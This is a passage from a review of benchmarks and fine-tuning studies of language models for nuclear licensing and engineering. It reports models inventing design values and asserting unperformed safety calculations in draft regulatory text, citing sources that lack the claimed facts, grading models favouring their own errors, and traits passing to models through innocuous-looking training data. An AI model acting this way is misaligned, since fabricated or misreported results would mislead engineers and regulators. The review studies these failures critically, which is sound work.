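In the first failure, the question was about Farley's design pressure, and the search returned an irrelevant page. The model replied that it did not know, as its instructions required.

In the second case, the model gave the correct design pressure, 54, but cited a table that does not contain it. The retrieved sentence mentions the table just after the design pressure, and Mapes and colleagues blame the document for pointing to the wrong place. But the sentence is mainly about the calculated peak pressure, and if the table is meant to show that figure, the model misread the sentence.

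In the third case, the search again found nothing relevant, and the model answered from what it had learnt in training. The answer was right, but no retrieved document supported it. The search failed partly because the question used the abbreviation CSS, while the plant's report spells out "containment spray system". Writing the name in full improved the search, but it still missed the right page.

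The fourth was the answer that garbled MSLB.

An automatic grader that scored answers by their closeness to the reference sentence would probably rank these four in almost exactly the wrong order. Three contain the requested fact and would score well, despite a false citation, a missing source and an invented accident. The reply "I don't know" would score close to zero, no higher than a confident error, although it is the only one of the four that could not mislead an engineer.

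Another trial tested the models' reading separately from the search. The researchers asked for the design temperature and pressure of the control rod drive mechanisms at Byron and Braidwood, and gave the models either 14 pages that a person had picked or 10 that a search had selected from 10,530. Both sets included the page with the answer, 650 °F and 2,500 pounds per square inch. AiVA found both values in each set, at least when paired with the better of two search methods. Phi-3 and the fine-tuned Phi-3.5 failed with both sets. This was only one question, but the result suggests that better search alone would not have been enough for the small models to answer correctly.

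### Invented values in drafted text

Having AiVA write a section of a request exposed errors that a question about a single fact would not. The draft that gave Farley the wrong water temperature was AiVA's section on control rod drive mechanisms. An expert who reviewed it for Mapes and colleagues found the wording mostly acceptable. The draft contained four temperatures and pressures, but the real Farley section contains no numbers. All four values were close to those in the Byron and Braidwood section but did not match them. Mapes and colleagues advise treating every value in such a draft as invented until someone has verified it.

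The more serious error was the draft's claim that updated earthquake and accident loads were within the allowable limits. Nobody had calculated updated loads. The sentence is standard in requests of this kind, but a plant that submitted it would be making a false statement to its regulator.

Retrieval did not fix these errors. With Farley's own documents available, AiVA again wrote that engineers had reviewed the design conditions, and it gave the construction code as the 1974 edition when Farley's is from 1968. The fine-tuned Phi-3.5 had copied another plant's section. When the researchers changed how many sections they supplied, its output contained invented details like AiVA's instead.

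Mapes and colleagues also had four models draft the whole technical part of the request. They scored each drafted section by its cosine similarity to the real one. Supplying the matching sections from earlier requests as templates raised AiVA's average from 0.264 to 0.392 and helped the other three models by similar amounts. Retrieval made no significant difference. Fine-tuning raised Phi-3.5's score from 0.356 to 0.374 with templates, which was statistically significant, and from 0.229 to 0.260 without them, which was not. Each comparison used three search settings on one document, so the results may not hold for another plant's request.

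The similarity score is also a poor measure of a draft's accuracy, since a draft could score high with every Farley value wrong. Real sections from other plants' requests also scored as similar to Farley's, and Mapes and colleagues acknowledge that the score is poor at detecting a changed number.

### The six questions behind the 100%

In February 2025, Mapes and colleagues asked five OpenAI-based systems for the containment design pressure at six plants or units, which cover 11 reactors. An expert had looked up each answer in the plant's safety analysis report. One model answered all six questions correctly. This result is the source of the claim in the Idaho report's summary that frontier models, the most advanced of the time, "achieved accuracies as high as 100%" at capturing nuclear knowledge.

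OpenAI's o3-mini-high got all six right in "deep research" mode, which takes about eight minutes to analyse documents for each question. The o1-pro model got four right in the same mode. Without it, o1-pro, o3-mini-high and AiVA each got two. Some of these correct answers may have been luck, since o1-pro without deep research answered 50 for four of the six plants, and the true value was 50 at only one of them, Braidwood.

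By the same calculation as for a sample of generated pairs, six correct answers out of six are compatible with an error rate of up to 39%. When the researchers added two words just to specify the unit of pressure, making the question "What is the peak design pressure of the Braidwood containment in psig?", they got incorrect answers. Mapes and colleagues conclude that the models were not robust. All five systems are now well behind the best available. Current models would probably do better, but six questions would be too few to show that either.

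### Two early tests with hand-picked questions

NuclearQA, a set of 100 human-written questions for language models, dates from 2023, before the Idaho project. According to Yuchi and colleagues, it included short factual questions and longer ones that required reasoning, with numerical answers, scientific answers or a mixture. Its five-step grading scale, from correct to nonsensical, lets graders distinguish a harmless omission from a dangerous fabrication, which right-or-wrong marking does not. With only 100 questions, however, scores have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

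In 2024, the Ontario group used questions and answers from the CANDU textbook to compare ChatGPT-3.5 with and without retrieval. In *Evaluating ChatGPT on Nuclear Domain-Specific Data*, one person judged whether the answers were correct, and GPT-4 scored them from 0 to 100 on helpfulness, groundedness, correctness, conciseness, coherence and detail. Most answers with retrieval scored between 90 and 100 on average, and most without it between 60 and 90. The person always rated the answer with retrieval as equal or better. The paper does not give the number of questions.

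The scoring penalized false answers only lightly, because correctness made up just a sixth of the total. An answer with zero for correctness and groundedness but full marks on the other four criteria would average 67, within the usual range for answers without retrieval. For example, the false reply that Class III power can fail for 72 hours was helpful in tone, coherent and detailed.

The set-up also favoured retrieval, because the questions came from the book that the system searched and the answer was always in it. That probably explains much of the contrast with Idaho, where retrieval from thousands of pages lowered the strongest model's score. Retrieval works well when the collection is small and certain to contain the answer, but utilities rarely have collections like that.

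### NuclearQAv2

In June 2026, Yuchi and colleagues published NuclearQAv2, a test 12 times as large as the original. It contains the 283 short-answer questions that Llama 3 70B generated, 206 numerical exercises from the source textbook *Introduction to Nuclear Engineering*, and 750 yes/no questions, some written by experts and some by Llama.

They ran each of nine models three times. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

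| Tested model | Yes/no | Numerical | Short answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 79.6 | 79.1 | 78.3 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.9 | 72.3 | 81.0 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.2 | 66.5 | 82.3 | 78.4 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 79.2 | 74.1 | 79.3 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4o | 73.1 | 67.0 | 74.8 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 76.0 | 57.1 | 67.5 | 70.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.7 | 47.1 | 48.7 | 62.4 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 57.0 | 58.4 | 70.8 | 60.4 |
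| Mistral 7B | 38.3 | 3.1 | 51.6 | 35.5 |

The top four models scored too close together to rank. Yuchi and colleagues report very small margins of error, but these reflect only how much a model's score varied between runs. With 1,239 questions, a score near 79% has a margin of about 2.3 points either way from the choice of questions alone. The results show more clearly that gpt-oss-120B, an open model that a utility can run on its own machines, did about as well as two of OpenAI's closed models, though stronger models have come out since.

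The overall score depends mostly on the yes/no questions, which make up 61% of the test. Nova Pro beat Llama 3 8B by 11 points on calculations and 22 on short answers, yet ranks below it overall because of the yes/no questions. These are also the easiest to guess. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is

s = k + (1 − k)/2,

so k = 2s − 1. GPT-5.2's 80% then corresponds to knowing about 60% of the answers. Mistral's 38% is worse than tossing a coin, which suggests that the model often failed to reply in the required format. The scoring program accepted only an exact "True", "False", "Yes" or "No" inside a special marker.

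For numerical questions, an answer â counts as correct if it is within 15% of the reference answer a:

|â − a| / |a| ≤ 0.15.

This allowance makes up for missing information in some questions. One published example asks how much natural uranium is needed to make enriched fuel that contains 1 kg of uranium-235, and the reference answer is 200 kg. The amount depends on how much uranium-235 the enrichment plant leaves in its waste, which the question does not specify. To make P kilograms of fuel, a plant needs

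F = P (x − w) / (n − w)

kilograms of natural uranium, where x, w and n are the shares of uranium-235 in the fuel, the waste and natural uranium (0.711%). Fuel enriched to 3% contains 1 kg of uranium-235 in 33.3 kg. If the waste contains 0.25%, F is 199 kg. At 0.2% it is 183 kg and at 0.3% it is 219 kg, both within the accepted range of 170 to 230. At 0.1%, the right answer would be 158 kg, and a model that gave it would lose the mark.

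The same allowance would be much too generous for design limits. If Mapes and colleagues had applied it to their containment pressures, o3-mini-high without deep research would have scored six out of six instead of two. A 15% error may be acceptable in an estimate of uranium needs, but 50 is the wrong design pressure for Farley.

The scoring software also raises doubts. The settings that Yuchi and colleagues print for numerical questions end a model's reply at the first full stop, which would cut 0.25 to 0. The best models' high scores suggest that the team ran something different or that most of the answers are whole numbers. For short answers, the printed code specifies GPT-J-6B as the grader, a 2021 model smaller than any of the nine it would have been grading. Its instructions require a correct answer to share some wording with the reference, so a perfect synonym could fail, and it does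 not see the question. Stronger models generally scored higher, so the grading cannot be arbitrary, but the number of answers graded incorrectly is unknown.

Llama 3 70B generated all the short-answer questions, but it came seventh of nine on them and got a third wrong. Given a passage, it could write a question and answer that it could not reproduce without the passage. This is some evidence that a model does not have an advantage on questions it wrote, and it supports the idea that a fairly weak generator can test stronger models if it has good source text.

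The yes/no results are less reassuring. Llama 3 70B beat GPT-4o by three points, and the much smaller Llama 3 8B came within two points of GPT-4o, although GPT-4o was far ahead of both on calculations. Llama generated the questions, so they may contain assumptions that favor Llama models. The Llama models may also answer "yes" more often, which would raise their scores if most of the correct answers were "yes". Yuchi and colleagues do not report how many correct answers were "yes" or "true", but they warn that models can exploit such patterns.

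### EPRI's test and the gap between formats

EPRI, the power companies' research institute, had far more expert help than any of the nuclear projects. For EPRI's *Benchmarking AI for the Power Sector* (2025), 94 specialists wrote and reviewed questions on 35 subjects. The American Public Power Association puts the total at more than 2,100 questions, drawn from public sources including EPRI's own reports. The test covers the whole power sector, and EPRI's summaries do not include separate scores for nuclear questions.

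The models first answered multiple-choice questions from memory, then again with web search, and finally answered open-ended versions. EPRI ran each test three times per model and gave the most weight to the hardest questions. The scores below come from EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025).

| Tested model | Multiple choice | Multiple choice with web search | Open-ended with web search |
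|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87 | 88 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 | 88 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84 | 88 | 63 |
| Grok 4 | 88 | 88 | 52 |

Grok 4 had the highest score from memory on multiple-choice questions and the lowest on open-ended ones. A utility that chose a model by its multiple-choice score would have picked the one that did worst on the questions most like an engineer's. The leading models scored only 46% to 71% on expert-level open-ended questions.

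Not all of the average drop of about 27 points reflects missing knowledge. A model that knew 76% of the answers and could always narrow the rest down to two options would score 88% on multiple choice by guessing between them, so guessing could account for 12 points of the drop. The question sets also differed, since EPRI (2026) specifies that it reworded only a subset of the multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones, and that subset may have been harder than the rest. The American Public Power Association, however, describes the open-ended questions as the same ones in a new form.

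Grading may also explain some of the drop. A program can mark multiple-choice answers with certainty, but marking open-ended answers requires judging their meaning. According to EPRI Journal, the institute graded automatically, with optional expert review for difficult or high-stakes answers, so some correct answers may have lost marks because of unexpected wording. Still, every model's score fell by more than 20 points, and EPRI's *The Power Sector’s AI Benchmarking Hub*, which the institute updates as it tests new models, continues to list open-ended answers as the harder task.

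This matters for the nuclear results because many of them come from closed-format tests. The NRC examination is entirely multiple choice, and most of NuclearQAv2 is yes/no. The Idaho test is the only large nuclear test with free-form answers throughout, which may be another reason its scores look low.

### What each kind of test can detect

Generated tests can have many questions and closely match a particular document. No expert-written test covers every page of the Farley request, and a utility could not expect anyone else to write one for its private manuals. With 450 questions, the choice of questions gives AiVA's score of 58.7 a margin of at most about 4.5 points either way, whatever the spread of marks. More questions would shrink that margin, but they would not fix wrong reference answers, missing plant names or a grader that rewards the wrong things.

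Such flaws do less harm when comparing two versions of a system, because both are tested on the same bad questions. The Idaho scores are reasonable evidence that AiVA had learned more about the request than Llama 3.2 3B had, but poor evidence that it had learned 58.7% of the content or that any particular score would be good enough for drafting. The NRC examination can support a judgement about whether a score is good enough because the regulator set a pass mark for people, and none of the generated tests has an equivalent.

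Experts can also write questions that have no proper answer. *PS-HalluBench* (2026), a test on electrical power systems, includes questions with a false premise and questions that the supplied evidence cannot settle. A model passes by rejecting the premise or declining to answer. The Idaho method cannot produce such questions because it starts each one from a statement in the document, so it does not test whether a model recognizes when it should not answer. *PS-HalluBench* uses only handwritten questions, to keep a generator's assumptions out of them. Two people prepared the reference answers independently and then compared them. This is more checking than any of the nuclear tests describes, and it helps explain why the test has only 200 questions.

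Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that Idaho National Laboratory and Atomic Canyon planned to release a comprehensive set of tests for language models and retrieval systems in nuclear applications. No results seem to have appeared. Atomic Canyon sells a product that such tests would measure, so it will matter who writes and checks the questions.

No published nuclear study has compared the same models' scores on generated and expert-written questions, although researchers in other fields have tested how well generated questions rank systems. Yuchi and colleagues have much of what they would need for this comparison, because their 750 yes/no questions include some written by experts and some by Llama 3 70B about the same textbook. However, they report only a single score for the whole set.

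## Experiments outside the nuclear field on generated training and test data

A generated test with some wrong reference answers can still be useful to a utility if it ranks competing systems correctly. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025), van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx checked whether generated tests do this. They used four document collections, two from Wikipedia and two from the software company Pegasystems. For each collection, they ranked the same retrieval systems twice, once with about 100 questions from people and once with 100 questions that GPT-4o wrote from a sample of the documents.

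They measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D),

where C is the number of pairs of systems that both tests put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Four systems make six pairs, so a disagreement about one pair gives (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

The first experiment kept the language model fixed and varied the search: one chunk, five, ten, or ten with no minimum similarity. The rankings mostly agreed, with τ averaging 0.84 across the four collections with answers scored by BLEU and 0.67 with answers scored by embedding similarity. The second experiment kept the search fixed and compared five language models. The rankings often disagreed, and for some collections and scores the generated questions reversed the human order.

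The good result is weaker evidence than it seems, because four of the 24 ways to order four systems give a τ of at least 0.67, so a random ordering would score that high one time in six. The four search settings also differ mainly in how much text they supply. More text usually raised the score on both tests, and agreement on that point alone produces a high τ. The human data is also only partly human in the two company collections, where real users wrote the questions but an expert produced the reference answers by editing a deployed system's output.

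Among the nuclear tests, the Idaho one compared language models on generated questions, the kind of comparison that proved unreliable here. The order of its three models is therefore less certain than the 26-point gap between the first and the last suggests. Van Elburg and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o's questions favoured models with a similar style, and that these questions were too simple and specific to show differences between models that appeared with vaguer, human-written questions.

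### Questions that are too easy to look up

Every system in the study scored higher on the generated questions than on the human ones. The top search result was often enough to answer a generated question, while human questions frequently needed more than one chunk. This is to be expected, because generated questions are written from a passage, whereas a user starts from a problem and does not know where the answer is. In nuclear documents, where a limit and its exceptions may be many pages apart, testing with such generated questions would make retrieval look better than it is.

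The generated questions in this study came from a simple prompt, and a better one can produce harder questions. For *FAB-Bench* (2026), a test on semiconductor manufacturing, experts rated three kinds of generated question, apparently out of 5. Questions that needed several documents averaged 4.12 for difficulty and simple look-up questions averaged 2.38, but both averaged 4.58 for accuracy. These accuracy averages could still hide serious errors, because a set in which one question in ten scored 1 and the rest scored 5 would average 4.6.

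The closest analogue to a nuclear licensing test is NEPAQuAD, a set of questions that GPT-4 wrote from expert-chosen excerpts of US environmental impact statements. *Benchmarking LLMs for Environmental Review and Permitting* uses these questions to compare how well models answer when given the whole document, retrieved chunks, or the excerpt the question was written from. On average, models did best with the excerpt, nearly as well with retrieved chunks, and worse with the whole document. When given the whole document, Claude answered more questions correctly than GPT-4, even though GPT-4 had written them.

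Retrieval did almost as well as giving the model the excerpt, so the search was probably finding the right passage most of the time. This could mean that the retrieval is good or, as van Elburg and colleagues' results suggest, that an excerpt is easy to find when the question was written from it. NEPAQuAD has no matching set of questions from professional permit reviewers, so it is unclear which explanation is right. The comparison of the three conditions carries over to nuclear work, and does for a whole test what the Idaho trial with hand-picked pages did for one question.

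### Grading models and their own output

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured how often grading models pass their own mistakes, using tasks where a program can determine the truth. Twelve models wrote answers and then judged everyone's answers against fixed criteria, such as "no commas" or passing a software test. For each grader, the researchers calculated

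R = (share of its own failures that it passed) / (share of unrelated models' failures that it passed).

A grader with no favouritism has an R of 1, however lenient it is.

On the simple instructions, eleven of the twelve graders had an R above 1, but most were only slightly above it, and the excess was statistically significant for just two. The effect was much larger on programming problems. GPT-5 had an R of 20 there, although it was also the most accurate grader, with 97% of its verdicts right. A strong model's own mistakes are likely to be harder to spot than a weak model's, but the researchers report that self-preference remained after they controlled for difficulty. A model that misunderstood a problem when it wrote the code may misunderstand it again when it grades.

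The size and direction of the bias depend on the model. On a medical test, GPT-5 rated itself about four points higher than a panel of models did, while Llama 4 Maverick rated itself more harshly than it rated others. *UDA* (2025) reports self-ratings ranging from 38% below to 90% above other graders' ratings. In Pombal and colleagues' experiments, a panel of five models from different families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

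Suppose a generator gets 50 answers wrong in a set of 1,000, and a grading model normally misses 20% of errors. The grader would leave 10 wrong answers in the set, or 15 if it were checking its own work with an R of 1.5. Using a different model as the checker is worthwhile because it would avoid the 5 extra errors, but the other 10 would remain. The bias matters less where a grader compares two versions of one system, as GPT-4 did in the early Ontario test.

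A grader can also favour a model that was only trained on the grader's text. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three generators then judged the trained models against one another. For each trained model, the researchers compared the win rate from its own generator with the average of that rate and the rival grader's. If its generator gave it 60% and the rival gave it 40%, the average would be 50%, and its generator's rate would exceed that average by 10 points, or 20% of the average.

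For GPT-4o and Gemini, the excess averaged 24% with one small model and 28% with the other. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero. Every large figure involved Gemini, so the effect differs between models. It grew with the share of generated data in the training set, was strongest for the smallest trained models, and particularly affected subjective judgements. A nuclear organisation that trains a small model on GPT-4o's pairs and asks GPT-4o which version is better could therefore get a misleading result, though the risk is lower if the questions ask for a voltage or a pressure.

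### Fine-tuning on facts that are new to the model

Training on nuclear question-answer pairs is usually meant to teach a model things it does not know. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found a drawback to doing this. They used question-answer pairs on general facts, such as where a town is, and first put each question to Google's PaLM 2-S many times. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

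The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it adapted to the known ones, and its accuracy on other questions fell as it learned them. A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u,

where k is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model now answers correctly, and u is the same for unknown facts. With a half-and-half training set, a model that has learned only the known half scores about 40.6%. Once it has learned everything, it scores 36.4%. Stopping early avoids most of the damage, but only because the model has not yet learned the new facts.

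In the extreme case, the researchers trained the model only on facts it didn't know. When they stopped training early, it still correctly answered 95.6% of the test questions on the facts it had originally known best. After 50 passes through the data, it correctly answered 55.8% of them.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer open models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, using 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and then tried ways to limit the damage. The results below are for a model with 1.5 billion weights.

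| Training | New facts learned | Other known facts still answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | – | 95.8% |
| Known and new facts | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Known and new facts, attention weights only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Known and new facts, self-distillation | about 93% or more | 91% |

Training only the attention weights, which control how the model combines information from different parts of a text, taught the model how to answer but hardly any facts. Self-distillation taught it both. In this method, the researchers trained the model briefly on known facts, froze a copy, and then continued training with a penalty whenever the model's word probabilities moved away from the frozen copy's. LoRA did not solve the problem, which matters because Lee used it, as did Hwang and colleagues.

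Kaplan and colleagues traced the forgetting to similar names. They taught the model 10,000 invented facts about which countries made-up places are in. Its accuracy on real places fell by 10.3 points when the made-up places had names like "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, but by only 2.1 points when the names were random codes. With a million facts, accuracy fell by 39 points for the blended names and by at most 4 for the codes. In effect, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also shifts the model's answer for Milan towards Greece.

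Nuclear facts seem prone to this interference because many have similar names but different values. Class I, II and III power have different voltages, and Millstone Units 2 and 3 have different design pressures. Nobody has repeated the experiment on such facts, and the invented place names interfered with facts that the model already knew well, whereas a small model may know few facts about nuclear engineering that well. But a plant that trains a model on its own limits should at least test whether the model still knows neighbouring plants' limits and the standard meanings of acronyms.

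A dataset's size does not protect a model from the side effects of fine-tuning. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to teach Llama 3.1 8B between 1 and 3,000 unknown facts; Lee's set of about 1,000 training pairs falls within this range. The model learned at least 98% of the facts in every case. As the number of facts rose, its score on a separate test of truthfulness tended to fall, and it answered "I don't know" less often. Where the training answers repeated a few names too often, the model started giving those names in answer to other questions. A nuclear dataset that mentions one plant's design pressure in dozens of pairs might have the same effect.

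Mixing ten known facts with each new one reduced the forgetting, but the model then learned only 48% of 3,000 new facts in the same number of training passes. Rephrasing each new question ten times kept learning at 99% but protected the old facts less well. Pletenev and colleagues tested the new facts with the same questions they had used in training, so the 99% result does not show that the model could use a fact in an unfamiliar question.

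A more drastic remedy is to train the model only on claims it can already recall. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split the answers in a general training set into individual claims and asked the base model five questions about each one. If the model could not recall a claim consistently, they rewrote the answer without that claim. They then asked the trained model for biographies of 500 people. The share of its claims that were supported rose from 36% with ordinary training to 56%. However, the model declined to answer 252 times, compared with 4 after ordinary training, and the number of supported claims fell by about half.

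The method would remove the facts that a plant wants to add, although more refusals might be welcome in a control room. Becker and colleagues recommend fine-tuning to change behaviour, and retrieval or further training on large amounts of plain text to add knowledge. De Costa and colleagues' preference for retrieval and the Korean results on AtomicGPT are consistent with this advice. The NRC examination study was probably less risky than a plant-specific project would be, because much of its material was general physics and engineering that a large model has already seen in training.

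### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Reading every generated pair may not reveal everything a model will learn from the data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a language model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the numbers alone. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) report in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* that the copy named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Cloud and colleagues call this effect subliminal learning.

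Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the two models having the same starting weights, so that the weights of the model with the owl preference differ from the other's only by a small shift. Training the second model to imitate any of the first model's output moves its weights partly in the direction of that shift, so it acquires the preference too. The same change would not correspond to the same preference in a model with different starting weights, and Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between such models.

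Gisler and colleagues tested text closer to question-answer pairs about reactors than number sequences are. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano rephrase ordinary sentences, some of them technical, as faithfully as possible, and a grading model discarded any that strayed from the original meaning. After fine-tuning on 10,000 sentences rephrased by a version of the model that preferred dolphins, the same base model chose dolphins 19 points more often than after training on neutral paraphrases. The gain was 11 points for eagles and two or three for elephants and wolves, and it was not statistically significant for owls. Even training on sentences that insulted dolphins increased the preference for them. When a question-answer pair is based on a document, the document likewise fixes most of the meaning while the generator chooses the wording, so an expert who checks the facts would not detect such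 a trait.

Later experiments show that the effect can occur without a shared starting point. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo repeated the number experiment thousands of times with small open models. When both models were the same, 97% of the trained models preferred the target animal more than any control model did, and the median gain among these was 35 points. When the starting weights and the order of the original training data both differed, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Between two model families, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points. Whether the models share a base is therefore still a good guide to how strong the effect will be.

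Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect was strongest at intermediate LoRA sizes and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when given the same opening instruction as in training, but in only 13% without it, compared with 9% before training. Tang and colleagues, however, did get transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model. Nuclear projects tend to use LoRA and a fixed opening instruction, so neither result gives them much reason to expect that they would avoid the effect.

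The effect extends beyond favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a model taught to count letters wrote answers to everyday requests, and fine-tuning the original model on those answers improved its letter counting by 16.8 points. No one has tested whether technical question-answer pairs can pass on a habit that matters in engineering, such as guessing instead of admitting ignorance, between models.

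This kind of transfer is unlikely in the published nuclear projects. Lee used GPT-4o to train a Google model. Hwang and colleagues used two Google models, but nothing in their study indicates that these share starting weights. By contrast, a utility that cannot send its documents outside may well use one open model both to write the pairs and to learn from them. If that model is unmodified, it can hardly pass on a trait to itself that it does not already have. The risk arises when the generator has had other training before it writes the pairs, for example on flawed data or by an untrusted supplier. For that reason, Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model wrote the data and testing that model directly, which takes much less work than inspecting thousands of pairs for a trait that may not be visible in them.

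### Model collapse

The best-known warning about generated data is a 2024 *Nature* article by Shumailov and colleagues, who trained each model only on the output of the model before it. According to *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024), rare cases disappeared over successive rounds of this training. This loss of variety and quality is called model collapse.

Suppose one pair in a set of 100 question-answer pairs covers an exception to a rule. If a model learns the proportions exactly and generates 100 new pairs, the chance that none covers the exception is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, the next model never learns the exception and cannot bring it back. If the new set covers the exception twice, the next model produces it twice as often, but later samples can still lose it. The chance that the exception has disappeared is about 53% after two rounds and nearly three-quarters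 after five. Sampling alone causes this loss, without an error at any stage, while the common cases survive.

In that experiment, each generation's data replaced the last. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping all the data. They trained small language models on a collection of children's stories, had each model write a new collection of the same size, and repeated the process. The models got steadily worse at predicting real text when the new stories replaced the old, but stayed as good or improved slightly when the new stories were added to the old. More data alone was not enough to prevent the decline, since models trained on a growing set of only generated stories still got worse, though more slowly.

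Their mathematics for a simple linear model shows why. If generated data replaces the old data each round, every round adds one unit of error, and the total after ten rounds is 10. If the set grows but contains only generated data, round i adds 1/i, and the total is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or about 2.9. If the original data and all the generated data are kept, round i adds at most about 1/i², so the total after ten rounds is at most about 1.55. It cannot exceed π²/6, or about 1.64, after any number of rounds.

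However, a model can avoid collapse and still be worse than one trained on the real data alone. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites later work in which this happened to a model trained on accumulated data. Researchers are also still studying the loss of rare cases, and *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) is about forecasting it early.

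Unlike these experiments, the nuclear pipelines run for a single round, and the generator works from a real chunk each time instead of from what an earlier model retained. If one set of pairs omits a rare exception, the exception is still in the document, and the next set may include it. The first round of the example still applies, because a generator that writes a few questions per chunk can leave out an exception just as a random sample can.

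Repeated rounds of training on generated text could still arise through the source documents. If plants begin to file license amendment requests drafted by language models, later pipelines will take chunks from those requests as real text. ADAMS keeps its old documents, so its case is closer to Gerstgrasser and colleagues' safer case than to Shumailov and colleagues' experiment. But if a filing included an invented value, like those in the Idaho drafts, that value would become source material for new question-answer pairs.

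## Validation asked for before safety-critical use, and what deployed systems have disclosed

An engineer can catch an invented value before it reaches a regulator, but someone first has to decide who checks what, and when. Boring, Spielman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)*, offer a framework for these decisions. They work at Idaho National Laboratory, where Mapes and colleagues ran the Farley tests, and they adapted the framework from one that Boring and others wrote in 2015 for evaluating nuclear control rooms.

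### The GAINE framework

GAINE divides the life of a language model into four phases: data, development, deployment and monitoring. Each phase has three types of evaluation, which makes 12 questions in total. Verification checks whether the model is built right, validation checks whether it works as intended, and benchmarking compares it with other models or with its own past performance.

| | Data | Development | Deployment | Monitoring |
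|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Are the data correct, and correctly processed? | Are the model and its training correct? | Does the system do what it should, within its guardrails? | Does it still do so? |
| Validation | Do the data represent real use? | Does the model do the task correctly? | Does it work for users on actual tasks? | Does it still work for them? |
| Benchmarking | Are quality and coverage comparable? | How does the model compare with earlier versions and competitors? | How does the system compare with earlier releases? | Has performance drifted? |

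The framework uses both automatic and human checks for verification and for validation. Subject-matter experts do the human checks for verification and users do them for validation, because a dataset can pass one and fail the other. For example, every answer about the containment spray system could match the plant's safety analysis report, and every question could spell out the system's name as the report does. The data would be correct, but they would not represent real use if the plant's engineers write "CSS", as in one of the Idaho trials.

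Boring and colleagues do not discuss synthetic question-answer pairs, but anyone who trains a model on them has to answer the questions in the data column. Correctness covers both the answers and all earlier processing of the text, so a misread "CROM" in a source document counts against the data as much as a generator's mistake does. The Ontario team's automatic scores do not assess the answers, so they provide no evidence of correctness. Experts can provide some evidence by reading a random sample of pairs.

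It is harder to show that a set of questions is representative. In van Elburg and colleagues' study, answers to generated questions were easier to look up than answers to people's questions, and Hwang and colleagues suspected that even the NRC's question bank had left a gap in their model's training. The Idaho method takes three facts from every page, so the number of questions is proportional to the document's length, and there is no reason to expect engineers' questions to follow the same pattern.

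When question-answer pairs test whether a model does a task correctly, a wrong reference answer also makes the test result unreliable. Someone therefore has to check the test data before relying on any score.

### The graded approach and two nuclear examples

GAINE uses what Boring and colleagues call a graded approach, in which the effort spent on evaluation matches the risk, so not every project needs all 24 checks. A small model with a narrow use unrelated to safety might need only a few, and a minor update to an established model might need only enough to show that it has not got worse. Some safety-critical uses might need all 24. The developer chooses the checks, and no rule in the framework ties them to a level of risk, so two developers could choose very different sets for the same tool.

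One of the two examples is Pantheon, a project to digitise the records of 52 historic research reactors at Idaho. Many of the records predate any standard way of classifying them, so an automatic checker has little to compare them against. Experts therefore have to review and classify them before automatic quality checks can begin. Anwar and colleagues proposed nearly the opposite for generated question-answer pairs, with automatic checks taking over part of the experts' work. The textbook they used is much tidier than old reactor records, but a plant's own archive may look more like Pantheon's.

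The other example is MIRACLE, a set of small language models that find and summarise documents in ADAMS. The evaluators first checked whether the categories in the data matched the way people classify documents, for example by separating records of corrected faults from the plant's design requirements. They then tested the models on general and nuclear questions. Finally, they compared a LoRA version, which had kept both its general and nuclear knowledge, with a fine-tuned model whose nuclear knowledge had replaced its general knowledge. Models with good automatic scores did not always get good results with users. Boring and colleagues give no figures, so the example shows that a project can follow the framework, but not that following it finds more errors.

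GAINE names broad types of evaluation, such as "automated data quality checks", but leaves specific metrics to later guidance and sets no pass marks. Two teams could therefore verify datasets in which 1% and 10% of the answers are wrong, and both could say they had followed GAINE. The framework is more definite about when people must be involved. Boring and colleagues want experts to certify any output for safety-critical use and to look for "invisible failures", in which a plausible answer hides a gap in the model's knowledge.

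### What regulators have published

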